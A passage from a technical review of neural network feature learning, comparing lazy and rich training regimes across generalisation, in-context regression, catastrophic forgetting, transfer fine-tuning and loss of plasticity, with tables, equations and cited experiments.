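| Half-angle of the cone | Lowest error in the cone | Highest error in the cone |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 10° | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| 20° | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| 30° | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With extremely small initial weights, the network ends up at the average and has an error of 4.2%, whatever the direction of its random start. Larger initial weights can lead to a better result, but also to a much worse one.

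In a simulation with 50 training examples in 128 dimensions, the extra error was lowest at an intermediate initial weight size and rose on either side, whether training stopped at a loss of 0.05 or 0.01.

The theorem is narrower. It gives only an upper limit for over-fitting, and it assumes that any two training examples point in broadly similar directions if they belong to the same class and in broadly opposite directions if they don't. The simulation dropped this assumption, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on it. Extending the explanation from two clusters of points to a ResNet on photographs is a larger step, and the evidence for it is mainly that both curves have the same shape.

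Petrini and colleagues also trace the harm to too few distinct features, but through a different mechanism. They argue that sparse features are wrong for a smooth target even if the data has no noise. For Yeom and colleagues, a single direction is exactly right for the target, but the network relies too heavily on a noisy sample when learning it.

### Why other sweeps favour ever more feature learning

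Many researchers expect stronger feature learning to always improve test accuracy. Some experiments seem to support this because of the range of scales they covered.

| Experiment | Network and data | Output scales | End of training | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 10 million | 70 passes | smallest |
| Geiger and colleagues | fully connected, clothing images | eleven orders of magnitude | every example fitted with a margin | large (lazy) |
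| Nam and colleagues | fully connected, 1,000 digits | 0.2 to 20 | all training examples fitted | smallest |
| Yeom and colleagues | ResNet-18, generated dog pictures | 1/1,024 to 4 | 80 passes | intermediate |

The scales in different rows aren't directly comparable, because width, parameterisation and the size of the targets also affect the regime. In the experiments where the smallest scale tested gave the best accuracy, an even smaller one might have done better. Chizat and colleagues could not go below α = 1 because training diverged there. They used the same initial learning rate for every α, the one that had given the best test accuracy, and smaller scales would have needed a smaller rate. Their experiments therefore could not have detected an optimum below 1.

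Yeom and colleagues varied both the output scale and the learning rate because, they note, the effect of the scale depends heavily on the learning rate. An experiment that changes the scale at one learning rate may partly measure how well that rate suits each scale. The conclusion from the experiments on grokking in transformers, described earlier, reversed for this reason.

The amount of data may matter most. In the two-cluster model, the average of the training examples approaches the true direction s as the number of examples grows relative to the dimension. Over-alignment then disappears, and the best initial weight size tends to zero. This may explain some results from online training, in which the network sees fresh examples at every step. Yeom and colleagues cite a later study by Atanasov and others for the view that stronger feature learning is better, and say that it used online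 training.

Yeom and colleagues tested how the best output scale changes with dataset size and width in a five-layer convolutional network. Their theory suggests that this scale falls as 1/(n²N), where n is the number of training examples and N is the width. The measured optima followed this rule closely, so a range of scales that contains the optimum for a small dataset may miss it for a large one.

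Nam and colleagues also found a link between the amount of training data and feature learning. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test error started to fall faster once the training set reached about 1,000 images. At about the same point, the network began to concentrate its outputs on far fewer features.

Architecture also affects the regime. Nam and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with and without batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input across a batch of examples. The network without it used many features and was close to the lazy end of their scale, while the network with it used only about 100 features, one per class, and was much more accurate. The VGG-11 of Chizat and colleagues had no batch normalisation, but the VGG-19 of Yeom and colleagues did, so the same output scale could make the two networks lazy to different degrees.

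The expectation comes partly from theory about very small initial weights and very long training, such as the result on diagonal linear networks in the previous section. Real training rarely reaches that limit. Yeom and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments with a wider range or more learning rates, so it is still unclear which of these explanations applies to each experiment.

### When the test set breaks a correlation

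A rich network can do worse than a lazy one for a reason unrelated to in-distribution accuracy. Nam and colleagues changed the digit images so that the first ten pixels encoded the correct label in the training images and a random label in the test images. A network could learn the training task from the digit, from these pixels or from both.

A four-layer network did worse on the test images when all its weights were trained than when only the readout was. The fully trained network came to rely on ten pixels, whereas the other kept using the whole image. Full training had also concentrated the network's outputs on ten features that were of no use for predicting the test labels.

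The second network relied less on the ten pixels because its random features mixed them with hundreds of others, so the readout could not easily isolate them. However, the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. On new images with the correct label in those pixels, the fully trained network would probably have been right almost every time. The experiment shows that random features can make a network less dependent on a shortcut, which helps out of distribution, but it is weak evidence about which network generalises better when the shortcut still works.

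### How much features change and how useful they become

Göring and colleagues argue that researchers confuse the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the features change, with the quality of the features. They define quality as the difference in test error between the trained network and kernel regression with the initial tangent kernel, both fitted to the same data. If the network does much better, its learned features must be better than the initial ones.

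Feature learning can greatly reduce test error. Göring and colleagues used staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, whose simpler terms help a network find the more complicated ones. With more than about 1,000 examples, a fully connected network had a test error orders of magnitude lower than that of its tangent kernel.

They then tested whether the amount of change in the tangent kernel indicates such an improvement by training networks on the true labels and on shuffled ones, from which a network can learn nothing that generalizes. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the kernel did not distinguish the two cases.

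On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with the true labels when there were about 3,000 or more examples. Changing the output scale by a factor of 100 removed this difference but hardly changed test error.

Nam and colleagues found much the same with a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Whether they shuffled none, a tenth or all of the labels, the network ended up with about ten important features, one per class, even when the classes were meaningless. In another run, they combined strong weight decay with a tiny learning rate. The alignment between the initial and final feature kernels fell to 0.20, so the features had changed a great deal, but accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing.

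A large change in the features is therefore poor evidence that they have improved. This fits the intermediate optimum, beyond which further feature learning lowers accuracy. Feature learning still matters for generalisation, and the staircase functions show that the right change can make an enormous difference. The shuffled-label test checks whether a measure of feature change distinguishes useful labels from useless ones. It doesn't show whether a network trained on the true labels should change its features more or less.

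### In-context learning with fixed features

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026), the paper on in-context regression from the previous section, also explains why lazy networks solve new problems before they memorise the training ones. Each input contains solved examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_L, y_L) and a new point x. The answers follow y = β·x plus noise, where the vector β defines the problem. The training data uses only a fixed set of these vectors.

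The solution that works for new problems is approximately proportional to

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,x_i\right)\cdot x$$

The sum in brackets estimates β from the solved examples, and the product with x applies the estimate to the new point. The result is a cubic polynomial in the input, so a kernel method can learn it without adapting its features. Recognising the particular problems in the training set requires higher-degree polynomials, which a kernel method learns later.

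Memorising raises the error only on entirely new problems. On the in-distribution test, which uses new inputs built from the training problems, error falls steadily with more data, so memorising helps on that test.

The number of solved examples, L, limits how much of the true vector β the degree-three solution recovers. With d input dimensions, it recovers about L/(L + d + 1) of β, which is 96% for L = 96 and d = 3 but only 54% for L = 7 and d = 5.

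Test accuracy also depends on the choice of training problems. In one experiment, a lazy random-feature network trained on four problems, chosen so that their vectors averaged to zero and varied equally in all three dimensions. It solved new problems almost perfectly and had not started to memorise after a billion inputs.

Transformers that learned their features behaved similarly, first approaching the solution for new problems and then memorising the 256 problems in their training set. Memorisation started much later when the training problems had fewer of the statistical irregularities that the higher-degree polynomials use.

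The paper concludes that in-context learning doesn't require feature learning but is more efficient with it. All the tasks are linear regressions on Gaussian inputs, which is very different from in-context learning in a language model.

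## Later tasks: forgetting, fine-tuning and the ability to keep learning

Training a network on a new task can overwrite features it learned on an earlier one, which lowers its accuracy on the earlier task. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The earlier training may also have reduced the variety of the network's random features, so that it learns the new task less well than a newly initialized network would. This is called loss of plasticity. A lazy network is less prone to both problems, but it also carries very little over from one task to the next.

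### Forgetting rises past a threshold

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained residual networks on Split-CIFAR10, which divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. Each network trained for five passes on one task before moving to the next, without seeing the earlier images again, and had a separate readout for each task. Graldi and colleagues varied the width of the networks and the feature-learning strength γ₀ (the inverse of the output scale), which ranged from almost lazy values up to 1.

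Forgetting was measured as a relative drop in accuracy. A network that falls from 100% to 80% has lost 20% of its accuracy, and one that falls from 40% to 30% has lost 25%, although it lost fewer percentage points. Without this correction, a lazy network that never learned a task well would seem to remember it well.

The features changed little and the networks forgot little below a certain γ₀, but both the change and the forgetting rose steeply above it. When the same networks trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning always lowered the test error. When they trained on the tasks one after another, the final average accuracy was highest near γ₀ = 0.1 at every width. Raising γ₀ to that value made the networks much better at learning each new task and added little forgetting, while raising it further added a lot of forgetting and improved learning only slightly. Since the best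 γ₀ doesn't depend on width, an engineer could find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

The threshold may be sharp partly because Graldi and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to γ₀². They cite evidence that the best learning rate grows more slowly than γ₀² in the rich regime, so their strongly feature-learning networks may have taken steps that were too large. The same scaling rule distorted the grokking experiments on transformers.

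### The tangent kernel between two tasks

The equation for the speed of learning also describes forgetting. Let r_i be the network's error on an old example and r_j its error on a new one. Only the new examples drive training, so the output on the old example changes at the rate −Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j. The loss on the old task, which is half the sum of the squared errors r_i², therefore changes at the rate

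$$\frac{dL_{\text{old}}}{dt} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new}} r_i\,K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j$$

The cross-task tangent kernel consists of the values K(x_i, x_j) between old and new inputs. If they are all zero, the network forgets nothing. The equation holds for any feature-learning strength, but in a rich network the kernel changes during training.

In a lazy network the kernel is fixed, so the final amount of forgetting can be calculated from the fixed-kernel solution. Suppose the network fits one old example exactly and then learns one new example. Each example has a kernel value of 1 with itself and k with the other. Correcting an error of 1 on the new example moves the output on the old one by k, so the squared error on the old example becomes 0.01 if k = 0.1, but 0.81 if k = 0.9. A lazy network can therefore also forget badly if its random features make the two tasks' inputs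 look alike. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) gives closed-form bounds on forgetting for lazy two-layer networks, in terms of the sample size, the width, the number of tasks and the training time, but leaves the feature-learning regime open.

Giving each task its own readout, as in Split-CIFAR10, removes one source of forgetting. Training the new readout doesn't change the old one, so the feature kernel drops out of the cross-task kernel, and a random-feature model with a frozen hidden layer forgets nothing. If the hidden layer trains lazily, the tangent part of the cross-task kernel remains. In the two-layer formula, this part now contains the product of a unit's two readout weights, one for each task, instead of the square of one weight. These products have random signs and mostly cancel. Ignoring constants, the cross-task kernel at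 width N is about 1/√N as large as the kernel within a task, which is 12.5% at a width of 64 and 1.6% at 4,096.

In a rich network, each unit changes by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so the old readout receives altered features no matter how wide the layer is.

### Why experiments disagreed about width

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether larger networks forget less. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that wider networks forgot less. Wenger and colleagues found that this advantage vanished with longer training, and Ramasesh and colleagues found that increasing scale reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks.

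Graldi and colleagues trace the disagreement to how much the features changed. Under the NTK parameterisation, which they treat as equivalent to PyTorch's default, wider networks are lazier, and they forgot less. Under μP with γ₀ = 1, which keeps the amount of feature learning the same across widths, wider networks forgot as much as narrower ones. When the team trained the NTK networks for longer, as Wenger and colleagues had done, the features changed more, forgetting increased and the benefit of width shrank.

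They also derived equations for an infinitely wide two-layer network that learns two tasks in turn, and solved them numerically for 30 images of digits. The solution showed the same rise in forgetting, and its best γ₀ agreed with that of the finite networks.

The finding on pretrained networks is related to how similar the tasks are. In one experiment, Graldi and colleagues used the same digit images for five tasks, shuffling the pixels differently for each task but leaving a chosen fraction in place. When they left more pixels in place, making the tasks more similar, the features changed less at any given γ₀, the threshold rose, and the best γ₀ moved towards 1.

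On Split-TinyImageNet, a set of photographs with many more classes, the features kept changing from task to task when each task had only two classes. When each had 40, raising γ₀ beyond a certain point *reduced* forgetting, because the first task had acted as pretraining and later tasks no longer changed the features much. The network was then effectively lazy, and greater width reduced forgetting even at high γ₀, as it had for the pretrained networks of Ramasesh and colleagues.

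### What a lazy network can carry over

A network that is also lazy on the first task has little to reuse on the second. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that it cannot transfer anything meaningful, because pretraining does not change its tangent kernel. The second task is a regression on the same random features, and pretraining changes only its starting point.

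A commenter objected that the starting point can matter because it can speed up training and, when many functions fit the new data, influences which of them training reaches. The post's author accepted this and weakened the claim from no transfer to the least transfer possible. By the author's account, transfer helps only if shared features, such as eyes, correlate with the output in the same way in both tasks, so flipping the sign of the new targets would turn a benefit into a harm. The commenter had also doubted that networks do well on a single task for one reason and transfer for an entirely different one, but moved somewhat towards the author's view on hearing that finite networks outperform their own initial tangent kernels, by a wider margin on harder tasks.

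In the fixed-kernel solution, the function learned in pretraining replaces the random initial function. The second task becomes kernel regression on the difference between the new targets and the pretrained function, so pretraining helps if that difference is easier to learn than the targets.

Suppose, for example, that both targets are linear functions of D independent inputs and equally large, with a cosine of ρ between their directions. Pretraining has recovered the first target exactly, and the new task has n examples, fewer than D. As a fraction of the target's variance, a lazy model's expected error is 1 − n/D if it starts from zero and 2(1 − ρ)(1 − n/D) if it starts from the pretrained function. Pretraining therefore helps only if ρ is above one half.

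Feature learning transfers something else. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analysed infinitely wide networks that pretrain with feature-learning strength γ₁ and then fit a second task on the frozen features, starting from an output of zero. For a two-layer linear network with unlimited pretraining data, the kernel after pretraining is the original one plus a term for the direction b of the first target:

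$$K(x,x') \propto x\cdot x' + \chi\,(b\cdot x)(b\cdot x'), \qquad \chi = \sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}-1$$

The extra term makes the later regression learn the direction b faster. With ν = n/D, its error is

$$(1-\nu)\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right)\right]$$

As γ₁ goes to zero, so does χ, and the benefit of pretraining disappears. For γ₁ = 0.1, χ is only 0.005. The table compares the two kinds of transfer when the new task has half as many examples as input dimensions.

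| Cosine ρ between the tasks | No pretraining | Lazy pretraining, old output kept | Rich pretraining (γ₁ = 10), output reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

The learned feature is just as useful when the second target has the opposite sign, since the new fit can give the feature a negative weight. It does no harm when the tasks are unrelated.

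That last property depends on the random features surviving alongside the learned one. Lauditi and colleagues also consider the extreme case of very small initial weights, where the kernel collapses onto the learned direction. The error on the later task is then 1 − ρ², or 0.75 for ρ = 0.5, no matter how many new examples there are. When pretraining data is limited, the learned direction also contains noise, and pretraining can do worse than training from scratch.

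They tested the theory on two-layer ReLU networks with 20,000 units. Pretraining on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes lowered the test loss on two other classes, from which the network saw 200 images. This held regardless of the feature-learning strength on the second task. In another test they used kernel regression for the second task, so the later training was lazy by construction. Richer pretraining helped most when the second task had few images. Lazy fine-tuning can therefore work well if the features come from rich pretraining. Pretraining didn't help when the first target was a more complicated polynomial than the second.

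### Reusing old features or finding new ones

When the network can also change its features during fine-tuning, the initial weights affect how much it reuses its old features. Anguita and colleagues worked this out for the diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own weights. They pretrain the network, keep its hidden weights, reset the readout so that the output is zero, and then fine-tune all the weights on a second task.

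The gradient of a readout weight is proportional to the hidden weight that feeds into it. In fine-tuning, the network therefore learns faster along the coordinates that pretraining strengthened, and tends to use them to fit the new data. Anguita and colleagues express this tendency as a penalty. Among all the coefficients β that fit the new examples exactly, gradient flow reaches the ones with the lowest total penalty, and the form of the penalty depends on the initial weights. The table lists their four regimes, where p_i are the coefficients learned in pretraining.

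| Fine-tuning regime | Initial weights | Penalty | New task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | hidden weights much smaller than the readout, small reset readout | Σ\|β_i\| | few coordinates, none shared |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | small overall, hidden weights larger than the readout | Σβ_i²/\|p_i\| | same coordinates as in pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | large overall, or large reset readout | Σβ_i² | many coordinates, none favoured |
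| Rich, dependent on pretraining | small overall, hidden weights somewhat smaller than the readout | between the first two | a few of the pretrained coordinates |

The third regime is where a badly chosen initialisation makes pretraining useless. The other three differ in how they trade reuse against sparsity.

Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't combine the strongest preference for few coordinates with the strongest reuse of pretrained features. Near any solution, the penalty grows like a power a of the coefficient β_i and shrinks like a power b of the pretrained coefficient p_i. The exponent a ranges from 1 (a strong preference for few coordinates) to 2 (no preference), and b ranges from 0 (no reuse) to 1 (strong reuse). Because a − b is always at least 1, a = 1 forces b = 0, and b = 1 forces a = 2.

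As an example of the trade-off in their formula, suppose that the squared initial weights of the two layers add up to 0.001 and that the readout is reset to zero. If the layers start balanced, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 13 times as large on an unused coordinate as on a pretrained coordinate with p_i = 1, for which a is 1.9 and b is 0.9. If the readout instead starts 14 times larger than the hidden weights, at the same overall scale, the penalty is only 2.4 times as large, and a and b fall to 1.2 and 0.2. A smaller first layer leaves smaller hidden weights after pretraining, so resetting the readout returns the network to a small total scale, from which it can learn features again.

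To test this on a deeper network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of every layer except the last stage and the readout improved accuracy after fine-tuning. So did a smaller overall scale and, for intermediate amounts of data, a smaller readout at the start of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions used in the last layer, and nearly all the remaining ones came from pretraining, as expected in the rich regime that depends on pretraining.

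Smaller early layers also helped with another optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the second task used photographs of house numbers. The ranking of individual scales sometimes varied, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Anguita and colleagues also pretrained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic with three moduli and fine-tuned it on nine. Shrinking its embedding generally lowered the error, and moduli that shared no prime factor with the pretrained ones were noticeably harder. None of these experiments controlled how many features the two tasks shared, so they support the advice about scale better than the map of regimes.

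### Losing the ability to learn

Fine-tuning usually involves one change of task. After hundreds of changes, a standard network may hardly be able to learn at all. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network to tell apart one pair of classes after another from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The tasks were all about equally hard. The network's accuracy on test images was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was about the same as a linear model's, or worse.

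Forgetting can't explain this, because the network was tested only on the task it had just learned. In another experiment, an 18-layer residual network received the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on the old ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate. Meanwhile, more and more of its units were active on less than 1% of inputs, and the activations of the others became less diverse.

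A network that has lost its varied random features may be unable to recover them. Dead ReLU units receive no gradient, and units with identical weights stay identical. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves a more general version, in which early tasks drive the weights into a region that the gradients of later tasks can't move them out of. Compressing features into few dimensions helps a network generalise on a fixed task, but it also drives the weights into this region.

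Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation. It is ordinary training, except that each step also gives a tiny fraction of the least-used units new random weights, like those at the start of training. The network therefore always has fresh random features for the next task to use or reshape, while the heavily used units keep what they have learned. On the ImageNet pairs, this method kept its accuracy over thousands of tasks and outperformed every other algorithm tested. On CIFAR-100, it entirely prevented the loss of the ability to learn.

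Continual backpropagation also helped in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk. Even with constant friction, a standard algorithm's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Continual backpropagation needed a slight weight penalty, because without one its performance was very sensitive to the settings.

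Adding fresh random units is apparently not the only way to preserve plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' own results on the ImageNet pairs, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, was enough for a network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Their conclusion that sustained learning needs a random component that gradient descent doesn't supply therefore looks too strong.

### Several causes with a common symptom

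Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that no single cause accounts for the loss. They define plasticity as the ability to fit new training data as effectively as a randomly initialised network, whereas Dohare and colleagues measured test accuracy. They identify several mechanisms that can act independently:

- **Dead units.** Just after a sudden change of task, the large errors can push a unit's input down for all examples at once, so that it switches off.
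- **Linearised units.** The same push in the other direction leaves a ReLU unit active for every example. It still receives gradients but computes a linear function, so the network loses expressive power.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights make training unstable or reduce the effect of each update, depending on the architecture.
- **Large targets.** If the targets share a big constant, the network devotes one dominant direction of its features to that constant. Pretraining on targets with a larger constant made later tasks harder to fit, even though the pretraining task itself never changed.

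The networks that had lost plasticity had similar tangent kernels, in which the gradients of different inputs pointed in similar directions. In the earlier example with two training inputs, raising the kernel value between them from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the time a network takes to learn the difference between their targets from 19 to 199 times the time it takes to learn their average.

A strictly lazy network probably can't lose plasticity, because its kernel never changes and it learns the thousandth task with the same features as the first. But its random features always limit how well it can do. A finite network's weights move slightly further from their initial values with each task, so it may not stay lazy through a long sequence.

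Lyle and colleagues got the best results by combining layer normalisation, which standardises the inputs to a layer's units for each example, with weight decay, which stops the weights from growing. With both, networks trained on 20 successive versions of a CIFAR-10 task tended to become more accurate over time. Resetting inactive units also improved on standard training, but it sometimes slowed learning on individual tasks. Dohare and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalisation made networks lose more of their ability to learn. The two papers used different tasks and measures, and their results don't show which difference explains the disagreement.

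The speed of the change also matters. When Lyle and colleagues replaced 1% of the labels at a time with new random ones, networks kept learning almost normally, but their ability to learn declined rapidly when 10% were replaced at a time. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks with abrupt switches between tasks may exaggerate the problem, and that gradual transitions reduce it.

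Language models also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on a sequence of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually lost plasticity. Larger models lost it later, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Plasticity also declined when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training.
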